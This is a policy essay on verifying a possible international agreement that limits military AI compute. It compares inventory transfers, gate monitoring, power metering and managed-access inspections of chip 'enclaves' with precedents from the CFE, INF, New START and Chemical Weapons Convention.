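Rauf calls paragraph 14 a loophole. He expects the three programs to remove several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium, some of it weapon-grade, from the IAEA's accounts. By the agency's standard, a thousand kilograms of weapon-grade uranium is enough for 40 bombs. He also warns that inspectors would lose "continuity of knowledge", meaning they could no longer show where the material had been since their last check.

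The Australian submarines should be easier to account for than most military equipment, because their fuel will arrive in welded reactors that need no refueling. An inspector could record each sealed unit when it arrives and when it leaves service decades later. An enclave, by contrast, would send failed chips out and bring new ones in every few months, and each exchange could allow error or fraud. Australia has also negotiated for years without settling the procedures for a handful of reactors. A chip agreement would do better to include transfer rules from the start than to leave each state to negotiate its own.

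### Soviet tanks that moved to the navy

A state can also take equipment out of a treaty's limits by changing how it records that equipment. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited tanks, armored combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Twenty-two NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed it on November 19, 1990, and exchanged figures on their forces the same day.

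The Soviet figures left out more than 6,000 pieces of equipment, according to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, a US commentary on the later settlement. The equipment belonged to naval infantry, coastal defense, the Strategic Rocket Forces, civil defense and other organizations that Moscow considered outside the treaty. The Soviet military had reassigned whole army divisions to the coastal and naval forces. In corrected figures a few months later, the Soviet Union accepted that some of the equipment counted but still excluded almost 5,500 pieces. The other 21 signatories found no basis for this in the treaty, whose counting rules covered equipment of these types with only a few listed exceptions. The US government did not submit the treaty to the Senate until the dispute was over.

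The Soviet government's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), issued in Vienna on June 14, ended the dispute. It capped the holdings of three of the forces at their levels on the day of signature:

| Force | Tanks | Armored combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defense | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |

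The coastal and naval forces kept their equipment, but the Soviet Union had to make equal cuts elsewhere. It promised to eliminate 933 tanks, 1,725 armored vehicles and 1,080 guns, matching the two forces' combined holdings, in addition to the reductions already required. Its total of 13,150 tanks west of the Urals would then include the two forces' tanks. If the navy gave up a tank, the army could have one more, so reassigning tanks no longer raised the total.

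Some of the terms were generous to the Soviet Union. It could meet the obligation for 753 armored vehicles by replacing the seats on one side with ammunition racks, which made them a type the treaty did not limit. Of 933 tanks, it had to destroy or convert only 467 within the treaty area. It could move the rest east of the Urals if it destroyed an equal number there and left enough visible evidence for satellites to confirm the destruction. Other states had no right to inspect those eastern sites.

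The rocket forces' 1,701 vehicles stayed outside the treaty's limits because they served internal security, but the Soviet Union accepted a separate cap on them and could give those forces only armored personnel carriers, not tanks or guns. The coastal and naval forces, by contrast, had to accept challenge inspections and report their equipment in as much detail as the army. Soviet negotiators reserved the right to refuse an inspection in exceptional cases but conceded that systematic refusals would break the agreement.

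Neither side gave up its reading of the treaty. The drafters invented the phrase equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories" to avoid stating whether the treaty limited the disputed equipment. In July 1991 the British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the Soviet Union would now comply with the limits in practice (Hansard, *HC Deb 11 July 1991 vol 194 c419W*, 1991).

Under another clause, which the US commentary describes as in many ways the most important, all land-based equipment of the limited types counts "irrespective of assignment" unless the texts specify otherwise. An AI agreement needs the same rule. If a government put a commercial data center under its defense ministry without moving any chips, the chips should stay on the inspected inventory. Only a recorded transfer across an enclave's boundary should change their status.

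The settlement left a related problem, the large amounts of equipment that the Soviet Union had moved east of the Urals, outside the treaty area, before the treaty took effect. In Hansard's *HC Deb 15 March 1991 vol 187 c711W* (1991), Hogg called this stockpile a cause for concern but acknowledged that it was not illegal. In its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet government later pledged to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armored vehicles and 7,000 guns there by 1995.

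A state negotiating an AI agreement could send chips abroad, or to sites that would later become enclaves, before the first count. The opening balance should therefore date from before the talks began, and inspectors should be able to check it against manufacturers' sales records.

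## Monitoring the perimeter and power supply of closed sites

Inventory records cover only the chips that a state reports moving. Other parties could look for unreported chips without entering an enclave by checking what passes through its gate and how much electricity it uses. The United States and the Soviet Union watched the gates of each other's missile plants for 13 years. Power limits have been tested less in arms control, but every working chip must draw electricity and give off heat.

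### Thirteen years outside two missile plants

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The ban on production was hard to check at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city near the Urals. Its factory had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars.

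*INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official US history, explains that the INF Treaty let each side station up to 30 inspectors at one plant. They could watch its exits around the clock and patrol its perimeter, but they could not go inside. On July 2, 1988, 24 Americans began work at Votkinsk and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived in Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile.

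The Magna plant covered 185 acres, and 400 to 500 vehicles passed through its gates in an average week. US staff had to declare any departing vehicle big enough to hold a Pershing II first stage, which was 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters across. Soviet inspectors then checked the cargo with a tape measure and a fixed rod.

At Votkinsk the Americans installed cameras, traffic gates, induction loops and infrared devices that measured the profile of passing vehicles. They also brought CargoScan, an X-ray machine that could measure a missile's second stage inside its closed canister. That stage was 2.87 meters long on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters on the SS-25, so the machine had to detect a difference of 20 centimeters. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also choose a missile and look into its opened canister.

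CargoScan caused the worst dispute. The Soviet side feared that X-rays would reveal secrets of the SS-25, and in early 1990 it objected to the storage of the data tapes, the operating procedures and radiation safety. On March 1 a railcar with a missile came out, and the American commander asked to scan it. The Soviet officials refused, and the car sat in a building in the American compound until March 9, when the Soviets moved it and two more missile cars out unscanned. The Americans took photographs and looked inside one canister, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedures. By the end of the month, the machine was scanning railcars.

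The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) gives the American share of the costs, in 1990 dollars:

| | Magna, with the US as host | Votkinsk, with the US as inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | $105–110 million | $45–50 million |
| Each year | $20–30 million | $10–20 million |

CargoScan cost about $40 million, including development. Although the Soviet inspectors never entered the plant, the US government reportedly spent another $100 million or so on securing communications around Magna to keep them from collecting information unrelated to the treaty.

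Monitoring under the treaty ended at both plants on May 31, 2001, when its inspection rights expired, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's fact sheet *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*. By then, Americans were also monitoring Votkinsk under START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. They measured vehicles, looked inside the larger ones and recorded an identifier on each missile, but START did not allow X-ray images. That monitoring lasted until START expired in December 2009.

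### A gate that checks for AI servers

Inspectors at Votkinsk watched for banned missiles coming out. Inspectors at an enclave would mainly watch for chips going in, and chips are much smaller than missiles. A server with eight H100s is about 90 centimeters deep, 48 wide and 36 high, and weighs about 130 kilograms. A size threshold for inspection low enough to include such a server would also include office furniture and crates of food.

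The amount of hardware involved makes the inspectors' job somewhat easier. The 630 H100s needed to reach 10^25 FLOP in a year would fill 79 servers weighing ten tonnes. An employee could carry a single chip in a bag, but moving all 630 at one per working day would take about two and a half years. The chips would also need server frames, power supplies and cooling parts, which are harder to hide.

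The parties could require all computer hardware to enter through the boundary room where inspectors already handle declared transfers. People and small packages could use another door. The host would open or scan any other load big enough to hold a server frame.

A scanner would revive the CargoScan problem, because it could reveal code machines or weapon parts inside the crates. A device that shows only whether a crate contains AI servers would expose less. Opening crates at random, as at Votkinsk, is simpler. Suppose an enclave receives 400 closed crates a year and inspectors may open any 40. If the host hides servers in ten of the crates, the inspectors have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. If it spreads them over 20, the chance rises to about 88 percent. The host would know these odds and might consider them too risky.

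The fence should run closely around the data hall rather than the whole base, because a base may receive hundreds of vehicles a day, while a finished data hall needs few deliveries. Inspectors who monitor only the gate cannot detect hardware that is already inside, so monitoring should begin before the building is complete, or inspectors should count the chips before the host closes the building to them.

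The parties could limit the speed of the data cables that leave an enclave, to keep it from sharing a training run with chips elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests such limits for groups of chips, with 128 as an example size. Patrols could look for newly dug trenches, which might hold undeclared cables.

Gate monitoring would be expensive for a small site. The United States spent roughly $25 million to $50 million a year, at 2026 prices, as inspector at Votkinsk. A thousand H100s cost about $31 million in 2025. Monitoring an enclave of that size could therefore cost as much each year as the chips inside it, which is another reason to limit the number of enclaves.

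### From megawatts to chips

A site's power supply limits how many chips can run there at once:

maximum chips = site power ÷ (overhead factor × power per installed chip)

The overhead factor is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. The difference goes mostly to cooling and to losses in electrical equipment. Power per installed chip includes the chip's share of the rest of the server and the network. For a site with 10 megawatts, an overhead factor of 1.25 and 1.4 kilowatts per installed H100, the limit is

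10,000 ÷ (1.25 × 1.4) ≈ 5,700 chips.

Newer hardware performs more computation with the same electricity. Nvidia's GB200 systems hold 72 chips in a rack that draws about 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip. The same site could run only about 4,400 of these chips, but each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so together they would match about 11,000 H100s.

The trend also appears at a single site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that a Google data center in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site will have 904,000 on 395 megawatts, which would reduce the power for each H100-equivalent from 1.19 kilowatts to 0.44.

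| Hardware in a 10-megawatt site | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 | 5,700 | 41 |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | 1.19 | 6,700 | 34 |
| GB200 | 0.72 | 11,100 | 21 |
| Google Omaha, 2028 (projected) | 0.44 | 18,300 | 13 |

The last column assumes 50 percent utilization. A power limit written for H100s would thus allow about three times as much training on the hardware that Epoch AI expects at Omaha in 2028. Since inspectors outside the fence cannot see which chips are inside, they would have to assume the most efficient ones available and lower the limit as hardware improved.

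The result is a true maximum only if both numbers in the denominator are the lowest plausible values. Efficient cooling can bring the overhead factor close to 1.1. Operators can also run chips below full power, which usually reduces their speed by less than it reduces their electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent implies that 10 megawatts could power 10,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice the number calculated above.

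### Meters, generators and fuel

The most direct check is a sealed meter on every power line into the enclave, placed at the substation so that nobody has to enter the data hall. The host and the inspectors could each receive a copy of the readings. An enclave with 1,000 H100s would need about 1.75 megawatts, roughly what 1,450 average American homes use.

Meters also record total energy use, which puts an upper bound on how much computing a site could have done. On H100s, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours and 9.7 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The example clause above allows an enclave 4 million H100-equivalent hours a year, or about 7 gigawatt-hours. An annual reading above that figure would show either a violation or a heavy load that the host had not declared. But on the 2028 hardware, 7 gigawatt-hours would cover nearly 13 million H100-equivalent hours, so an energy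 allowance would need the same regular cuts as a power limit.

Grid meters don't measure electricity that the site generates itself. Data centers normally have backup generators that can carry the full load, and a host could run them every day. To supply 1.75 megawatts, diesel generators would burn more than 11,000 liters a day, so inspectors at the gate would notice a 30,000-liter tanker arriving every two or three days. Gas, however, can arrive through a buried pipe, so the pipe would need its own meter, and inspectors should also check the generators' output lines.

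Many data centers have two supply lines, each able to carry the whole load in case the other fails. An enclave that needs 1.75 megawatts might therefore be able to draw 3.5, enough for 2,000 H100s. A sealed switch that lets only one line operate at a time would keep the backup without doubling the power available.

### Cooling equipment and heat seen by satellite

Where no meter exists, analysts can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that large data centers can be found mainly because their chillers are hard to hide. According to *Methodology*, Epoch AI's researchers find sites through news reports and satellite images, study the images together with permits and company disclosures, and then use models to estimate power, computing capacity and cost.

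The cooling model estimates capacity from the number and diameter of the fans and the area the equipment covers. TechSpot reports that these estimates can vary by up to a factor of two, depending on fan speed. If the same fans could be cooling 10 or 20 megawatts of total load, the site could hold 5,700 or 11,400 H100s. If the analyst does not know the type of chip either, the upper figure rises to about 36,600 H100-equivalents on the 2028 hardware.

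Epoch AI's estimates have much narrower margins of error when it can combine images with permits and hardware specifications. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, for example, mixes tents, rented space and ordinary data center buildings. beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that it sized the site from land use maps, gas turbine permits and images of cooling equipment. A military would be unlikely to publish such permits for an enclave.

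Other analysts cannot easily repeat the analysis of satellite images of data centers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch AI has published its general method but not detailed instructions for reading the images, and the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own model privately. A treaty body would need a method that both sides could test on sites with known power use.

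Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so an infrared image of a warm cooling plant shows that a site is running, though weather and the time of day affect the reading. A host could also make the plant look cooler by releasing heat into a river or a base's heating system. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that US intelligence agencies develop satellite and infrared monitoring of foreign AI compute, alongside intercepted communications, human sources and chip sales records. It argues that governments might want an agreement before more precise tools are ready.

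### Other heavy loads and small sites

Military bases use electricity for things such as radars, workshops and housing. Suppose a base draws 20 megawatts and inspectors can explain all but 5 percent of it. The unexplained megawatt could run about 570 H100s, or enough of the 2028 hardware to equal about 1,800 H100s. Metering the enclave separately removes this uncertainty for declared chips, but the power used by a hidden room elsewhere on the base could still be mistaken for ordinary load.

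Small sites are even harder to monitor. Sixteen H100s need about 28 kilowatts, as much as two dozen homes, and satellites would not be able to identify them by their cooling equipment. Power monitoring is therefore most useful for detecting a large expansion at one site, while scattered clusters have to be found through chip sales records or informants.

National grid data could expose larger undeclared sites. Harack and colleagues suggest comparing a state's declared data centers with information about its electricity network, but note that a map of the network is valuable to an enemy. The two sides could submit their data to a secure computer that reports only discrepancies. This could still leak both sides' secrets. The inspecting side might design its questions to learn about unrelated parts of the grid, and the host might infer from those questions what the other side's spies can see.

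Harack and colleagues point out that the chance of evading a set of independent checks is the product of the chances of evading each one. A host with a 20 percent chance of getting past one check and a 5 percent chance of getting past another has only a 1 percent chance of getting past both. Gate and power checks are not fully independent, because a state that acquired faster, more efficient chips would find both easier to evade. It would need fewer crates and less electricity for the same amount of computing.

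### Data centers on military land

Harack and colleagues think an inspector walking through an AI data center would learn little beyond its layout, the hardware present and how it is connected. The greater risk is what the inspector might see on the way there, so they advise building AI facilities away from other secret equipment, though they accept that some may have to be close.

The United States has been making military and Energy Department land available for data centers. An executive order of July 23, 2025 told the Defense Department to identify suitable sites on military installations and lease land there for data centers. The same week, the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the government stores weapon-grade uranium, and Savannah River in South Carolina, which processes tritium for nuclear warheads. In October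 2025, the Air Force offered companies about 3,100 acres on five bases.

Federal land offers space and sometimes existing power lines, and companies may value the guards. But under an AI agreement, commercial chips on a base would normally belong to the inspected inventory, so foreign inspectors would need regular access to the base. The chips might also be only a few hundred meters from an enclave. Staff could then move them into it by forklift without passing the base's outer gate, and a shared power line would carry both sites' loads.

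Good planning could prevent most of these problems. A commercial data center could be built at the edge of the base with its own road, fence and power line, and the government could redraw the base's boundary to exclude it. An enclave may need to be close to secret work, but it could still have a separate fence and power line, which would cost far less to include during construction than to add later.

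### What a power record reveals about operations

A rival could learn much more than the number of chips from a meter that took a reading every second. The readings could give warning of an attack and show when the staff worked and which crises drew their attention.

| Reading | Use to inspectors | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Every second | Total energy, and clues to the type of computing | Individual jobs and sudden bursts of work |
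| Every hour | Total energy and peak demand | Shifts, exercises and responses to a crisis |
| Every month | Total energy, and so a limit on chip-hours | Long campaigns and gradual growth |
| None, with a capped supply line | A limit on chips running at once | Almost nothing about daily work |

Suppose an enclave's power use rises from its normal one megawatt to 1.75 megawatts for three days before an operation. Daily readings would jump by 75 percent, but the total for a 30-day month would rise by only 7.5 percent. Inspectors who received that total a month late would get no useful warning of the operation. Monthly totals are frequent enough to enforce an annual limit on chip-hours, but too slow to catch a large enclave that could finish a forbidden run in a few weeks.

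Inspectors could cap a site's power supply without taking readings. They would set a circuit breaker on the supply line to the agreed maximum and seal it, and the breaker would cut the power if the site drew more. The military might object that the power could be cut in the middle of an operation, but it could avoid this with control software that slows the chips as the site's power draw approaches the limit.

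The host could also hide its activity by drawing the maximum power all the time and running the unused electricity through heaters. At $80 per megawatt-hour, a constant 1.75 megawatts would cost about $1.2 million a year, far less than the price of the chips. The meter readings would still confirm the limit on chips but would no longer show how many hours the chips had run. Negotiators would have to decide which limit they needed to check from outside, or rely on the chips' own reports for the hours.

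### Separating training from other computing

Large training runs can leave a recognizable pattern in power use. The chips calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results and then start again, so their power use rises and falls together. Meta reported that these swings reached tens of megawatts when it trained its Llama 3 models on tens of thousands of chips. Running models for users usually produces a less regular pattern that follows demand.

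Inspectors probably could not rely on the difference. Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying computing by its power use would be difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive inspectors. They think temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could record the power patterns of known tasks for reference. A military would probably refuse that access in an enclave. Harack and colleagues conclude that the power use of a whole site reveals very little about its computations.

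IFP considers power metering and related verification tools immature, and says that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people worldwide work in the field. It proposes prizes for methods that identify types of computing from power readings and similar data. High scores on records from cooperative data centers would be weak evidence that a method works on an operator with something to hide, because that operator can change the power pattern. Batteries can smooth out swings in power use, as can running unneeded calculations during pauses in the real work. Honest operators also smooth their power use to protect the electricity grid, so a smooth record would not prove deception.

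Even a method that judged each day's record correctly 95 percent of the time would raise about 18 false alarms a year at an enclave that never trained a model. A correct alarm might not show a breach, since an agreement with a training threshold would allow smaller runs. Inspectors would need to know the size of the run, and the total energy used is better evidence of that than the pattern of use.

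*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives power meters a more modest role at inspected sites. The operator declares its computing tasks, and inspectors rerun some of them on secure machines to check the declarations. Meters then help show whether the declared tasks account for all the computing the site could have done. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems with this method, including how to predict a task's power use. At an enclave, the host would declare no tasks, so inspectors would have nothing to compare with the meter readings and could use them only to estimate an upper limit on the site's computing.

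## Inspections with restricted access and cleared escorts

Gate checks and power meters limit how much hardware can enter an enclave and run there, but inspectors have to go inside to count the chips. In a restricted-access inspection, known in treaties as managed access, the host covers equipment, limits the inspectors' route and escorts them, but lets them answer one agreed question.

The Chemical Weapons Convention contains the most detailed rules. Under its challenge inspection procedure, a member that suspects a breach can demand a visit to any site in another member's territory, including a military base. In 1984 the United States proposed short-notice inspections of government sites with no right of refusal. It later backed away from this, partly out of concern for its own secrets, and the negotiators settled on managed access as a compromise.

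### A challenge inspection from request to report

Part X of the convention's Verification Annex sets out the procedure, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reproduces the text. The requesting state writes to the head of the OPCW and to its Executive Council, a body of 41 member governments. It names the state to be inspected, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the suspected breach, and gives the information behind its suspicion. The council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 governments, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope.

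No citizen of the requesting state or the host state may join the inspection team. The requesting state may send an observer, who can make recommendations and call the embassy but cannot direct the inspectors. The requesting state can also withhold the site's exact location until shortly before the team travels, which gives the host less time to prepare.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Host learns the location | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the point of entry |
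| Host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after the team's arrival |
| Host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after arrival |
| Team reaches the perimeter | 36 hours after arrival, or 24 at a declared facility |
| Perimeter talks end | 72 hours after the team reaches the site |
| Host gives access | 108 hours after arrival |
| Inspectors finish | 84 hours after access begins, unless the host agrees to more |
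| Team submits a preliminary report | 72 hours after returning to base |
| Host receives the draft final report | 20 days after the inspection |

The requesting state draws a perimeter around the area to be inspected. The perimeter must run at least 10 meters outside any building and may not cross an existing security fence. If the host objects, it can propose a larger perimeter that encloses the original and stays close to it. If the two sides cannot agree, the host's perimeter applies after 72 hours, but the host must still give access to the area inside the original one. A dispute can therefore delay the inspectors and keep them farther away for a few days, but it cannot exclude buildings from the inspection.

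Meanwhile the team secures the site by monitoring what leaves. Inspectors photograph and log the traffic at every vehicle exit and may examine departing vehicles under managed access. They may also take air, soil and wipe samples in a band up to 50 meters wide outside the perimeter. They may not inspect people, private cars leaving the site or anything entering it.

These rules would need changes for AI chips. With the minimum notice, a host has about a day before anyone must record departing vehicles, and it can keep inspectors out for up to five days. Chemical weapons can leave evidence for much longer than that. British chemists found breakdown products of sarin in soil from a Kurdish village in Iraq four years after an attack. Chips leave no such residue, and a server with eight H100s would fit in the back of a private car.

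A declared enclave could have much shorter time limits. For most declared chemical facilities, the briefing before access may last no more than three hours, so inspectors can enter 27 hours after reaching the country. An AI agreement could also require the permanent monitors at an enclave's gate to log every vehicle, including private cars, from the moment the host receives notice.

### What the host may hide and what it must do in return

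At the site, the inspectors negotiate with the host over what they may see. The host may remove secret papers from offices, put covers over displays, stores and equipment, log off computers and switch off instruments that show data. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for the convention's listed chemicals or their breakdown products, so that a laboratory learns nothing about a new explosive or rocket fuel.

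The host may also offer random selective access, in which inspectors pick a set number or percentage of the buildings and see only those. They can pick rooms inside a sensitive building the same way. In exceptional cases, the host may admit only one inspector to part of the site.

For each covered object or closed room to which the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion by other means. The host might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. If the suspicion concerned 200-liter drums of nerve agent, the host could keep a narrow cabinet locked and let the inspectors measure it to confirm that a drum would not fit. Measurement would also work for servers, because a locker 20 centimeters deep cannot hold one.

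Inspectors must start with the least intrusive method that could answer the question, and they may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. The host can ask the OPCW to remove confidential information from the final report before other governments see it.

"Every reasonable effort" is a vague standard, and inspectors cannot force entry. But they must assess in their final report how much access the host gave and whether it was enough to do the job, so a host that conceals too much risks a report that does not clear it of the accusation. Some governments may prefer that to exposing a secret, especially if they expect allies on the Executive Council to protect them.

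### Why the host chooses the escorts and the inspectors choose the rooms

Escorts at a secret site need security clearance for everything the inspectors might see. No government would give that clearance to someone a rival picked. Escorts also need to know where the secrets are, because a label that means nothing to a visitor may identify a weapon program. At a data center, they would need enough technical knowledge to notice, for example, that a cable layout shows which machines work together.

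The general inspection rules in Part II of the Verification Annex give escorts considerable control. The host's staff take photographs for the inspectors and normally collect samples while the inspectors watch. Escorts attend interviews and can object to a question as irrelevant. They can keep an inspector out of a closed area while the two sides discuss alternatives. But they may not delay or obstruct the inspectors, who keep the right to communicate with their headquarters.

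When an escort objects to a question and the chief inspector insists on it, the team puts the question in writing. Inspectors can record any refusal, along with the host's explanation, in the report's section on cooperation. If they cannot establish what an object or building is for, they can ask for a photograph of it. If a problem is still unresolved when the inspection ends, they include it in the report with the photograph attached. The host's representative countersigns the preliminary findings to confirm having read them, which does not imply agreement.

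The inspectors must choose the rooms, because a host with something to hide would show them only rooms with no violations. An escort could still interfere by declaring a chosen room unsafe or saying the key is lost. An AI agreement could remove most of the benefit of such obstruction by requiring inspectors to count any chosen room they cannot see as containing as many servers as its floor space and power supply allow. This would also give an honest host a reason to open the room.

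### Managed access in nuclear treaties

The IAEA's Additional Protocol is a supplementary agreement that widens the agency's inspection rights. Under Article 7, a state can ask for managed access to protect information that would help others build nuclear weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. Military secrecy as such is not one of the listed grounds. The arrangements must not prevent the agency from obtaining credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

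Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice under the protocol, or two hours if they want to see another building at a site they are already visiting. Article 7 lets a state identify in advance the places where it may want restrictions, so the two sides can settle the procedures months before an inspection instead of arguing during it. The drawback for an enclave is that a rival would learn from the list which rooms to spy on.

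The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, limits how much area the host can close to inspectors. They would search up to 1,000 square kilometers for signs of an underground explosion. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would have to approve the inspection, whereas a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless that convention's council stops it.

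Within the search area, the host may declare restricted-access sites of up to four square kilometers each and 50 square kilometers in total, which is 5 percent of the largest permitted search area. Inspectors may place equipment up to the boundary of such a site and look into its open spaces. If they credibly show that they need to enter to complete their task, the host must admit some of them for specific work. An AI agreement could similarly limit the share of an enclave's floor that the host may close completely.

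New START, the US-Russian treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026, offers the closest model for counting hardware kept under covers. The host declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose a missile to check. The host put a separate cover over each object on the missile's front end, so the inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their shapes.

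In 2005 the US State Department complained that, under the earlier START treaty, Russian covers and the way crews fitted them had sometimes kept inspectors from confirming that a missile carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to it. A rule for covered servers should therefore specify the largest permitted cover and require a separate one for each server.

### What trial inspections found

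In 1967, the United States ran an early trial, Field Test 34, at four of its own nuclear facilities. Teams of mock inspectors with different levels of access tried to confirm the destruction of nuclear warheads, some of which were fakes. Teams with more access were better at recognizing the fakes but learned more classified information, and even the most restricted visits revealed some.

British officials were more encouraged by the practice challenge inspections they held at military sites in the late 1980s. They concluded that a well-prepared host could protect its secrets even at very sensitive sites without turning inspectors away, and Britain promoted managed access in the chemical weapons negotiations. However, a government testing its own sites faces less risk than a real host, because its mock inspectors are fellow citizens who will not pass what they notice to a foreign intelligence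 service.

In 2009 Britain and Norway rehearsed the dismantling of a nuclear warhead. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed host, and Britain supplied the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the weapon. The inspectors could follow a sealed container through the process, but the seals could not prove that the container had held a real warhead at the start. Seals on a server rack have the same limitation, since they only preserve what someone verified before attaching them.

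The IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. It asked for access in early 2012 but did not get in until September 2015. Iranian staff took the samples while the agency monitored them with cameras, and then the agency's head walked through an empty, renovated building. The IAEA concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building's purpose. It also said that Iran's earlier work at the site had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened there.

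The host's staff handled the sampling at Parchin, but the visit was still of some use. The three-and-a-half-year delay in access did more damage to the inspection. With chips, a delay of a few hours could do as much damage, because trucks could take them away unobserved.

### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

In *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* (2013), Gade, a former chief inspector at the OPCW, calls the challenge inspection the most significant aspect of the convention. Yet according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member had requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. Members had also never requested an investigation of alleged use, the convention's other special procedure.

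Member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had cause to request a challenge inspection in Syria. On April 7, 2018, a Syrian government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people and injuring more than 500, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020). The article's subtitle describes such a request as "uncharted territory". Member states have instead preferred ad hoc missions, which the OPCW has carried out in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom.

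Sudan became another test in March 2026, when the United States asked it to declare any production facilities and chemical munitions. The request, made in the US *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026) to the OPCW's Executive Council, followed a US determination in April 2025 that the Sudanese government had used chemical weapons the year before. Sudan denies the accusation. Flatoff (2026) reports in *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* that a committee appointed by Sudan's government said in July it had found no evidence, and that the US ambassador replied that domestic procedures were no substitute for independent verification.

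In September, The Washington Post reported on leaked material that pointed to 290 chemical munitions and two sites linked to making and testing them. Weapons inspectors and other experts told the newspaper that confirming this would require access to sites and witnesses, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). The negotiators designed challenge inspections for these circumstances. The National (2026) pointed out that any member could request one and that Sudan could not simply refuse.

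Several governments asked Sudan for clarification, a milder procedure than a challenge inspection. Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026) reported that on November 23 the OPCW's director-general offered Sudan technical help with an investigation and said the council was still considering the matter. Sudan sits on that council until May 2027. As of early December 2026, no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection.

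The threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations, but that explanation is hard to believe where governments already think a violation took place. A formal accusation does serious diplomatic damage, and the accused may respond with an accusation of its own. The accuser also has to consider that the inspectors may find nothing. A guilty government could present that result as proof of innocence, even if the inspectors had been delayed for five days and shown covered equipment.

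Practical obstacles add to the reluctance. As of May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not designated points of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use. Only three-quarters had issued or promised inspectors the required two-year visas or let them enter without one. Governments have little reason to fix these problems because nobody uses the procedure.

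New START instead let each side make up to 18 inspections a year without accusing the other of anything, and the two sides carried out 328 in total before the pandemic interrupted the visits in 2020. The contrast with challenge inspections is a strong argument for giving each enclave a fixed number of visits a year. Challenge inspections would still have a role in the search for undeclared sites, and the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues includes them for that purpose. At declared sites, the draft would initially give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, which is far more than an enclave's owner would accept.

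### A visit to an AI enclave

Suppose an enclave has 20 rooms large enough to hold servers. The host declares 120 servers containing eight H100s each, or 960 chips, in six of the rooms. Inspectors may visit four times a year and enter eight rooms each time to check whether the enclave holds more chips than declared.

The inspectors give 24 hours' notice. After that, no computer hardware may pass through the gate in either direction, and the monitors there check every vehicle. Staff cover the equipment in all 20 rooms because they do not know which rooms the inspectors will pick. Each server gets its own rigid cover, which hides the labels, indicator lights and cable connections but leaves the server's outline visible.

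When the inspectors arrive, they hand over their phones and watches. The host supplies tape measures and flashlights from a stock that both sides have already examined. An officer gives the inspectors a plan of the building and a list of how many servers each room contains. The inspectors draw eight numbered balls from a bag only after they have the plan and the list. Both sides immediately seal the doors of the eight matching rooms so that nobody can move servers out before the count.

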